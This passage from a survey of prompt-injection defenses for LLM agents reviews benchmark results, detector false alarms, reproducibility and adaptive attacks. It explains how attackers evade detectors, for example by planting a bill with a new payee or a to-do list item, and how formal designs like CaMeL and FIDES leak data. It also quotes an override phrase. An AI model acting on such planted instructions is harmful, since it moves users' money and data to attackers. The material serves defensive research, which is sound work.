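| Keyword filter | 98.4% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 99.3% | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| A second model as judge | 100.0% | 83.9% | 99.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.8% | 86.8% | 99.7% |

The numbers are hijack rates, the share of cases in which the agent called the attacker's tool because of the injection. Only one of the 18 combinations of model and defense lowered the rate, by half a percentage point. Spotlighting, which had reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDyn, was the worst option for Qwen3-14B. These models may be too weak to use spotlighting's markings, or the extra text may distract them, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

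The very high baselines call for caution, though. Narisetty and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 19.0% on Banking for an undefended model from the same family as Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 97.4% here. Different attacks and a different subset of tasks could explain part of the gap. The scoring may explain more, because many banking tasks require the same transfer tool that the attacker wants the agent to use. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, rescored 258 attack runs from another test and found an attack success rate of 21.7% when any call to the attacker's tool counted, but only 1.2% when the arguments also had to match. It is unclear whether Zhu and colleagues' figures contain the same error. Mistral-7B's baseline was 99.7%, so a defense could hardly have raised it, and the results for that model mainly show that no defense helped.

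Zhu and colleagues had more success with a detector that reads the model's internal activations. On Qwen3-14B, it caught 97.1% of hijacked runs at a 5% false-positive rate. But they trained it on 80% of the recorded runs and tested it on the other 20%, which involved the same bank, tools and kinds of attack, so it would need its own transfer test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defenses on input that contained no attack at all. They suspected that models trained on attack examples learn what attacks look like instead of what they try to do. Their argument can be put in terms of mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *z* be the label of a training example (attack or harmless) and φ(*x*) some surface feature of the text *x*, such as its position in the prompt. If

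*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*),

the surface feature predicts the label much better than the intent does. Training can then reach a low error by rejecting any text with that feature, including harmless text.

To test whether a question's position affects refusals, the team put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. The same model without StruQ refused 0.5% and 4%. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second ones. These methods come close to teaching a model to ignore any second instruction, because a later instruction in their training data is usually an attack. But an application that puts two legitimate requests into one prompt would lose most of the second answers.

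The team also tested detectors on 113 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, and then on the same prompts with those words removed:

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, with attack words | Flagged after removing the words |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

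The trigger words account for more than half of the false alarms from Protect AI's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They explain much less for the other three detectors, so something else about these prompts sets those detectors off. Prompt Guard 2's low false-alarm rate on this set doesn't measure how many attacks it catches.

Both transfer studies used fairly small open-weight models, and neither shows how the latest commercial models would behave with the same defenses. For AgentDyn, Li and colleagues kept the model constant and changed the tasks. Most of the five defenses they compared kept utility under attack above 50% on AgentDojo, and utility fell sharply only on AgentDyn. The undefended model scored around 50% on both, so the new tasks were not simply harder for it.

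Newer evaluations cover more models. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests seven defenses, including Progent and Spotlighting, on five models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. It runs each combination of model and defense 90 times without an attack and 1,433 times with one. It also tests the planning defense DRIFT both in full and with only its injection-removal component, which helps separate what each part contributes.

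### Why a result may be impossible to repeat

An exact rerun needs the original model, and commercial models quickly become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how language models infer the structure of prompts, collected its measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, 10 of its 15 models were no longer available, so nobody could run the study as designed. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that retired models were the only obstacle to reproduction specific to language models. The others also affect ordinary software engineering research.

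A model can also change while keeping its name. *Position* (2025) notes that providers update closed models silently and may add filters before or after them, so an outsider may not know which system a test measured. Incomplete reporting makes this worse. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language model security and found that 53 (73.6%) gave too little information to identify the exact model. The missing details include the snapshot and the quantization level, which is the numerical precision of the stored weights and can alter the output. Open weights avoid much of this problem because anyone who keeps a copy of a model such as Qwen2.5-7B can run the same model years later.

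Results for closed commercial detectors can become impossible to reproduce, because other researchers can't go back to an earlier version once the vendor retrains the detector. For example, Li, Yu and colleagues' figure of 58.5% for Lakera Guard applies to the version they tested.

System-level defenses are hard to reproduce for a different reason, which is that much of their behavior comes from policies and prompts written for particular tools. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn from a fixed version of the official code and changed only the identifier used to call the model. But it left CaMeL out of a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, because CaMeL's policies are benchmark-specific and writing new ones would have meant replacing the core of the defense. For another defense, it used GPT-5 in a role that the original paper had given to Claude Opus. Such substitutions are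 often unavoidable, but a poor result may then be due to the new policy or model rather than the design. In Progent, a model writes the policy during each run, so rerunning the released code can give different results unless the policies from the original runs are also published.

Results can vary randomly between runs even when everything else stays the same. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated their AgentDojo runs with undefended GPT-4o, overall utility under attack varied by 2.6 points either way, but the spread was 6.8 points in the Travel suite. Narisetty and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 6.2 points for attacks on undefended agents in the Slack suite, even at a temperature of 0. A five-point difference on one suite, from a single run of each system, is therefore weak evidence that one defense beats another.

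Saved records of each run would solve some of these problems. Shaw audited a benchmark that had stored only overall percentages, so nobody could tell from the published results that 39 of its 43 attack texts had never reached the agent. Shaw's replacement saves every tool call with its arguments and result, along with the model, the software versions and the defense's decisions. Researchers can then apply corrected scoring to old runs even after the provider has retired the model, because they don't need to call it again. But the records can't show how the defense would have responded to a different attack.

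### The maintenance record

Code that still runs in a laboratory may have no maintainer. The dates below come from package listings and repository indexes, supplemented by the studies that used the software.

| Software | Publisher | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich group | Version 0.1.35, October 27, 2025 |
| CaMeL research code | Google Research | Last change around June 2025 |
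| FIDES notebook | Microsoft | One recorded upload, around mid-2025 |
| Progent | UC Berkeley group | Narisetty and colleagues ran it in 2026 |
| Protect AI detector | Protect AI | Model from 2024; related toolkit updated around December 2025 |
| Prompt Guard | Meta | Related toolkit updated in May 2026 |

AgentDojo has the fullest record. Debenedetti and colleagues released 30 versions between June 18, 2024 and February 24, 2025. Development then slowed, with six more versions by late October 2025. The last of these, 0.1.35, was still the latest in April 2026. An early package page carried a warning that the programming interface might change, which is a reason to record the package version along with the version of the tasks.

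Google's researchers released CaMeL's code as a research artifact with no planned support or bug fixes, according to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, an index entry from May 27, 2026. The entry adds that the interpreter may contain bugs and might not be fully secure, and that the code is not a Google product. It also found no license in the project's description, so it is unclear whether a company may use the code commercially. *Evolution Under Fire* could still run the code for research in 2026, but a company that wanted CaMeL's protection would have to maintain its own version.

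FIDES, the information-flow control system by Costa and colleagues, has even less public code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *fides*, the repository holds a tutorial notebook that Microsoft tested with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. As of about September 2025, it had no releases and no open issues. The notebook has five forks, so the lack of open issues more likely means that few people depend on it than that it works well. Microsoft's later work on information-flow control for its products is in other code, so the notebook is a poor guide to whether the company has continued to develop the idea.

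In the repeat study, outsiders could still install Progent's code and run it in its default configuration. This is evidence that the software works, but not that the Berkeley group fixes bugs or would respond to a security report.

The dates for the two detectors are the hardest to interpret, because the updates may have changed only documentation or unrelated tools. The SourcePulse entry also lists LLM Guard, Protect AI's security toolkit, last updated about five months earlier, and PurpleLlama, Meta's repository of security tools, updated four days earlier. Only a new version of a detector's weights, with a description of the new training data, would show that the developer had retrained it.

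### Retraining a detector and updating a rule engine

A detector becomes outdated when the text it screens changes, because its weights were fitted to the attacks and harmless documents its developers collected for training. If attackers move from "ignore your previous instructions" to plausible office emails, the detector may miss them. It may also flag new kinds of harmless text, such as the command "override the default setting" in technical manuals that a company starts sending through its agent.

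To fix this, the developers have to collect new attacks and harmless text, label both, and train again. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend including harmless examples that resemble attacks on the surface, so that the wording alone no longer predicts the label. The developers then have to choose a new threshold and retest for missed attacks and false alarms, because reducing one can increase the other. A vendor can do this work for all its customers, but they still have to install the new version and check it on their own documents.

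A rule engine doesn't need retraining when attackers find new wording, but its rules need updating when the tools change. Suppose the software team with the bug-report agent adds a tool that posts summaries to a public chat channel. A rule that covers only public comments on bug reports will not stop a leak through that channel. Someone has to label the tool as a public destination, label the text it returns as untrusted, and decide which tasks may use it. A renamed argument or a new file type can require similar changes.

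If the engine blocks unknown tools by default, a forgotten update will stop legitimate work and users will probably complain, but if it allows them, the update leaves a gap that nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this point, where someone must decide which data to trust at the system's boundaries. They found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to make that decision.

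Progent needs maintenance when the agent's tools change and when the language model that writes its rules changes. It enforces those rules deterministically, but the model writes and updates them, so a new model can change the agent's permissions. For engines with handwritten policies, the organization that runs the agent has to do most of the work, because an outside developer doesn't know which of its tools can send data out or which folders are confidential.

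## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defense

Most of the attack success rates so far come from static attacks. Adaptive attacks usually succeed much more often, although the size of the increase depends on the attacker's model, budget and view of the system.

### Propose, score, select, revise

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them against the defended agent, selects the most promising, and revises those for the next round. The attacker can do this by hand, have a language model write the candidates, or use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the results. An attacker who has the target model's weights can also compute gradients to estimate how swapping one token for another would change the output.

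Scoring candidate attacks is often the hardest step. The agent either makes the attacker's transfer or doesn't, and early candidates almost always fail, so a yes-or-no score doesn't show which ones came closer to working. *Learning to Inject* instead compares each candidate with the best one so far. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues had a second language model grade attempts from 1 to 10. Scores can also be misleading. In the team's tests of StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, without defeating the defense, so they checked all the attacks by hand.

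A search for attacks that finds nothing is weak evidence that a defense works. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections and tests the models with a published reinforcement-learning attack. For most combinations of model and defense, the reward stayed at zero, so the attack never learned anything. The paper leaves these runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and it claims robustness only against static attacks.

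Security researchers insist on adaptive tests because the attacker chooses the attack. Since the 19th century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a system works (Kerckhoffs's principle), so that its security doesn't depend on a design that may leak. Machine learning researchers learned a similar lesson when variants of known attacks repeatedly broke published defenses for image classifiers. Ma and colleagues note that a later study broke 13 defenses whose developers had already used adaptive tests.

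Giving the attacker even one extra round can change the result of a security test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's earlier responses and adjusts its attack. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the attack success rate was 0% to 1%, so a test that stopped there would have made every defender look safe.

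### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks on 12 defenses whose original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The research team included members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The team's attacks on these two succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases.

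The other ten defenses address prompt injection. The team tested eight of them on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, Travel and Workspace suites. In the automated attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and each case allowed up to 800 queries to the defended agent. The table gives the results for seven defenses, with two models running the agent. The median is the number of queries needed for the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

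| Defense | Clean utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
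| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The eighth defense, Meta SecAlign, is a trained model, so it has no row of its own. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded against the undefended agent in 75% of cases.

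Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on Spotlighting had success rates "as low as 1%", while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In their detailed results, the 1% is for Spotlighting running on top of Meta SecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% with no defense, so Spotlighting offered little protection there even against the static attack.

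PIGuard held up best of the four detectors, but it halved the number of tasks the agent completed. The texts that passed the detectors often read like ordinary notes about office procedure. A detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of harmless mail.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text, and MELON flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack search given no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases, because some texts happened to trigger the malicious call only in the original run. Attacks written with knowledge of the design used instructions that applied only to the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

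The tests of the last two defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, were simpler and involved no tools. The attack on StruQ succeeded every time. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and treats the input as safe if the model repeats the key. The attacker's input passed this check but still switched the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

### A contest with more than 500 people

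The same team also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 participants wrote injections for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the human attackers, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

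The contest is less informative about how much each defense slowed people down. With MELON, the share of submissions that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Prompt Guard, the share that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector is unlikely to make an agent that much easier to hijack, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted a text that worked. Each comparison also uses only one pair of tasks.

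Nasr and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They followed each defense's own test procedure, so the success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defenses. They mostly attacked each defense separately, while products tend to combine several. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for detectors, the confidence score for each attempt, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They skipped CaMeL, Tool Filter and similar designs that set the agent's plan before reading any outside data, since the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen cases. The results therefore apply to prompting, training and filtering, and provide little evidence about system-level defenses.

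### AutoDojo and the attacker with a small budget

Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who sees only how often a planted text succeeds. The attacker has no access to the agent's reasoning or the detector's scores, and doesn't know which defense is running. Each planted text also has to work for every user task in which the agent reads that document, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

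AutoDojo starts with texts from existing attacks and ranks them by number of successes. In each round, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) takes the five best, proposes reasons they worked or failed, and writes one new text. AutoDojo tests the new text against the defended agent and adds it to the ranking. After six rounds, it reports the best new text. The team tested ten defenses on five models, using the 389 cases in AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini.

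| Defense | Method | Clean utility | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warning before each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
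| DataFilter | Model that rewrites tool results | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Controls data flows in a program | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | Traces where sensitive arguments came from | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% in the static test to 28.0%, or about 109 successful attacks, when the attacker adapted. In one attack, the attacker's text was written as a normal bill with a new payee account. It contained no sentence that read as an instruction to the agent, so PIGuard passed the bill unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

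Attack success rates rose less for system-level defenses. Successful attacks on DRIFT more than doubled, but only from about 10 cases to 25, while Progent's rate barely changed. The Progent result is consistent with earlier attacks by its own developers, who measured success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to Narisetty and colleagues. DRIFT may be more exposed because it uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. CaMeL and ROPE check where a tool argument came from, so new wording alone doesn't help the attacker if the defenses' policies are correct.

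The system-level results call for some caution. To save money, the team developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT with one helper model in the defense and measured them with another, so an attacker who practiced on the real configuration might do better. ROPE and AutoDojo also have the same lead author and three other authors in common, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

Some AutoDojo rates in the table are lower than the static ones. Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to report a newly written text, even when one of its starting texts worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two rates is a safer estimate.

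Several defenses considerably reduce the number of user tasks an agent completes. The undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 38 of 57 tasks, compared with 25 under PIGuard, 28 under DRIFT and 15 under CaMeL. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 points on the three models the paper features most, but by almost 11 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On AgentDyn, where agents have to follow instructions they find along the way, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of its tasks under Progent and 43.3% under ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defense.

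With its small budget, AutoDojo was much less effective against some newer models. Its attacks succeeded in 8.7% of cases against an undefended GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. When PIGuard defended the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, AutoDojo still raised the attack success rate from 0% to 8.2%. PIGuard also cut that model's clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The two studies report very different attack success rates with the PIGuard detector in place. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 71% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDojo succeeded in 4.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues' search had up to 800 queries and access to the detector's scores, and it could tailor each text to one user task. The models and test suites also differed, so neither figure is a general success rate for adaptive attacks against PIGuard.

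More information doesn't always help an attacker. When Ma and colleagues told AutoDojo's attacking model why each text had failed and showed it PIGuard's scores, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model focused on evading the detector and wrote texts too mild to influence the agent. Ma and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a gap this size may not hold up in a repeat.

### Why vague requests are easier to hijack

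Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups by how much the user leaves to the agent. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one typed out in the request. In the second, the user names the action but the agent must look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill. In the third, the action itself comes from outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

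| Defense (GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo attack) | ASR, action left open | ASR, details left open | ASR, fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

If the user asks for a specific address change, a transfer to a stranger is out of place, and both the model and a filter can compare it with the request. But if the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, the attacker only needs to add an item. The agent is supposed to act on the items, so the planted one doesn't have to override anything or even look like a command.

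Progent and DRIFT avoid most of this because, for many vague requests, they allow only tools that read data. The attacker's transfer then fails however the attacker words the instructions. But the same rule can also block the actions on the user's list.

The figures for the vaguest group are uncertain because it contains only four user tasks, which make up 24 attack cases. PIGuard's 54.2% is therefore 13 successes. In AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks, the pattern appeared again in the GitHub and shopping suites but not in the daily-life suite, where the agent took much the same steps for every kind of request and encountered the planted text about equally often. Still, people use agents largely to avoid spelling out every step, so the risk is probably higher in ordinary use than in tests made up mostly of precise requests.

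### How reliable automated attacks are

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares how often two well-known automated attacks succeed against agents with no added defense, using 80 AgentDojo task pairs. GCG uses the target's weights to choose strings of odd-looking tokens to place around the attacker's goal. TAP needs only the target's responses. One language model writes and refines plausible messages, and a second one grades them.

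Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%, even though TAP had less access to the model. In a smaller test, GCG did no better than a version that picked replacement tokens at random, so the gradients added little. GCG is therefore not a very demanding test of a defense.

Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate fell to 4.7%. But the attack ran four times on each task pair, and at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the pairs. The 30% figure matters more if an attacker can retry. GPT-5 often stopped to request more details from the user, which ended the attack, and it mostly ignored messages that claimed authority. The texts that worked looked like expected document content or presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task.

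The choice of attacking model made a large difference. When the same text had to work across many tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the writer raised TAP's success rate from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. Safety training made some attacking models refuse the task and led a few to write injections that warned the target not to trust them. The grading model was also unreliable, since only about half of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that it rated as successful had worked.

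GCG strings also transferred poorly between model families. Strings that worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore can't count on strings prepared on a free model to work on a commercial one. Hofer and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test for TAP's plain-language messages.

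Adaptive attacks have since become more effective with stronger attacking models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 agents search for injections together, sharing notes and a ranking of the best attempts. The tests covered 100 simulated scenarios, with up to 320 queries in each. Agents running on Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash never succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320.

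The model under attack was the same in all these tests, so its perfect score against the Flash models depended on which model was attacking. Resistance measured this year may therefore overstate how well the same model will resist next year's attackers. Attackers also benefit from experience. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash using a fixed list of strategies, it failed to succeed within 150 queries in 34 of the 100 scenarios. When it could add each new success to the list, it failed in only 5.

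These numbers don't describe a Gemini product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses outside the model and used harmless goals, such as logging a health reading that nobody had asked for. A model might do that even if it would refuse an obviously damaging action. In a separate test, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial interface with its outside defenses on. A version of the swarm running on a weaker model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 queries, compared with 2 for the only other public adaptive attack they could find.

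They also report that attacks from a large public contest, the Gray Swan Arena, now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But contestants wrote those attacks against earlier models, so replaying them on a new model tests it only against static attacks, however clever they are.

### Whether a breakable defense is worth having

Researchers agree on most of these results but disagree about what they mean for people who have to protect an agent. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Nasr and colleagues set a similar standard, under which a defense isn't robust if any adaptive attack gets through. On this view, a filter that stops 99 attacks but misses the hundredth hasn't solved the problem, because the attacker will find the one that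 works and reuse it.

The case for keeping imperfect layers is that many attackers don't try very hard. A detector that blocks well-known attack texts stops people who copy them from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader strategy. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defense instead of relying on a hardened model alone.

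A detector that forces an attacker to make more attempts is more useful when the attacker can't practice in private. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the detector PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. Anyone with an account on a public product can run those queries against their own copy of the agent, where no victim sees the failures. At the 2024 price of an AgentDojo run on GPT-4o, about 6 cents a case, the queries would cost roughly $2.60 instead of 70 cents, which is probably too little to deter an attacker who is after a company's bank account. If the agent is a company's private system with unknown tools, each failed attempt has to go to the real target, where somebody may notice it.

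Adding layers doesn't necessarily multiply their strength, because an adaptive attacker searches for a single text that passes all of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports results for PIGuard in front of two models: Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, which is the same Llama model with added security training. The search succeeded in 61% of cases against Llama and 64% against SecAlign, so the training didn't lower the success rate. It did roughly double the median number of queries a successful attack needed, from 45 to 93.

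Retraining a detector on the new attacks has a similar limit, because the attacker can repeat the same process against the retrained version. Ma and colleagues still think retraining is worthwhile, since it makes a lightweight filter harder to fool. But they doubt that any defense based on recognizing malicious text can hold up against an attacker who keeps adapting, and they see more promise in rules about where a tool's arguments may come from.

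A layer also has to stop enough attacks to justify the legitimate work it prevents. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Prompt Guard lowered clean utility by 2 points and the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 94%. PIGuard lowered the success rate to 71% but reduced clean utility by 35 points. Few companies would accept that loss when most adaptive attacks still succeed, but Prompt Guard might be worth running just to catch careless attackers.

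The more serious danger is that people will let an agent do more because its defense scored well on a static benchmark. If the agent can only draft replies for a person to check, a filter reduces the number of bad drafts, and an attack it misses does little harm. But if a company lets the agent send payments unsupervised because the same filter had a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, one missed attack can do far more harm than all the blocked ones would have.

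## What proofs and deterministic rules guarantee

System-level defenses held up better against adaptive attackers than detectors and marked prompts did. Three of them, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, come with formal claims about what an attacker cannot do. Those claims hold only if someone has supplied the right labels, rules or approvals, and all three leave some attacks out of scope.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

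CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never receives emails, web pages or other untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and returns results such as a name or a summary. It has no tools, so a planted instruction that takes it over cannot make it call any.

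Willison illustrates CaMeL with a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch the meeting notes, have the quarantined model find the document's name in them, look up the file and send it. The privileged model writes the program without seeing the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and records where each value came from. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block a sensitive step that depends on untrusted data or ask the user to confirm it.

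*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control flow integrity. The trusted plan alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Text planted in the meeting notes can't add a step that emails the whole folder to a stranger, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong document name, so the program sends the wrong file. Preventing that requires a policy on the data itself, such as a rule that the agent may send Bob only files he already has permission to read.

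CaMeL tracks data to enforce such policies, but nobody has proved that the tracking catches every forbidden flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL's developers left this formal work for later, and describes two leaks.

One leak arises because CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only on lines that run. Suppose a program must not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. CaMeL would block an email that the program sends only when the balance is high. But suppose the program also has two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start as true. If the balance is high, the program sets *tmp* to false. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. At the end, *rich* is true exactly when the balance is high. In that case, the program skipped the line that changes *rich*, so CaMeL still treats *rich* as public and allows an email that depends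 on it.

The other leak comes from a Python loop that wraps the interpreter and retries after a failure. The tracking doesn't cover this loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit of it.

An attacker would struggle to use the *rich* leak on purpose, because the privileged model writes the program without reading any planted text, but the examples are a good reason not to treat CaMeL's data tracking as proven. To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to show that its label tracking is sound for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. In 1,296 attacked runs of their agent on AgentDojo's Banking suite, two attacks still succeeded.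 Sound tracking can't rule this out, because an attack may use a data flow that the policy allows.

### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

FIDES, the Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When a tool or model produces something from several inputs, FIDES marks the result as untrusted if any input was untrusted, and lists as its readers only the people who may read every input.

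Microsoft explains the rule with an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but has no right to see them yet. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. If the agent reads both and writes a summary, the summary's readers are the people on both lists:

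{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent may show the summary to Alex but can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the calculation would be different:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The agent could then send Marco the summary without asking. FIDES has no precise way to tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so the rule is safe but sometimes too strict. It gives the same result even if the summary never mentions sales.

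Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. An integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. On its own, the confidentiality rule wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it would limit who could learn anything from that email. In the team's tests, tools that send messages had to satisfy only one of the two rules. If Alex explicitly told the agent to send Marco the figures, and the agent hadn't read untrusted text, FIDES could treat this as Alex's own decision to share them.

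In a simple agent, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most consequential actions from then on. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables, much as CaMeL does. The planning model receives a name such as #read_emails_0 and can pass it to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarize the contents into a new variable. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses its next step after each result. It can also read a variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted.

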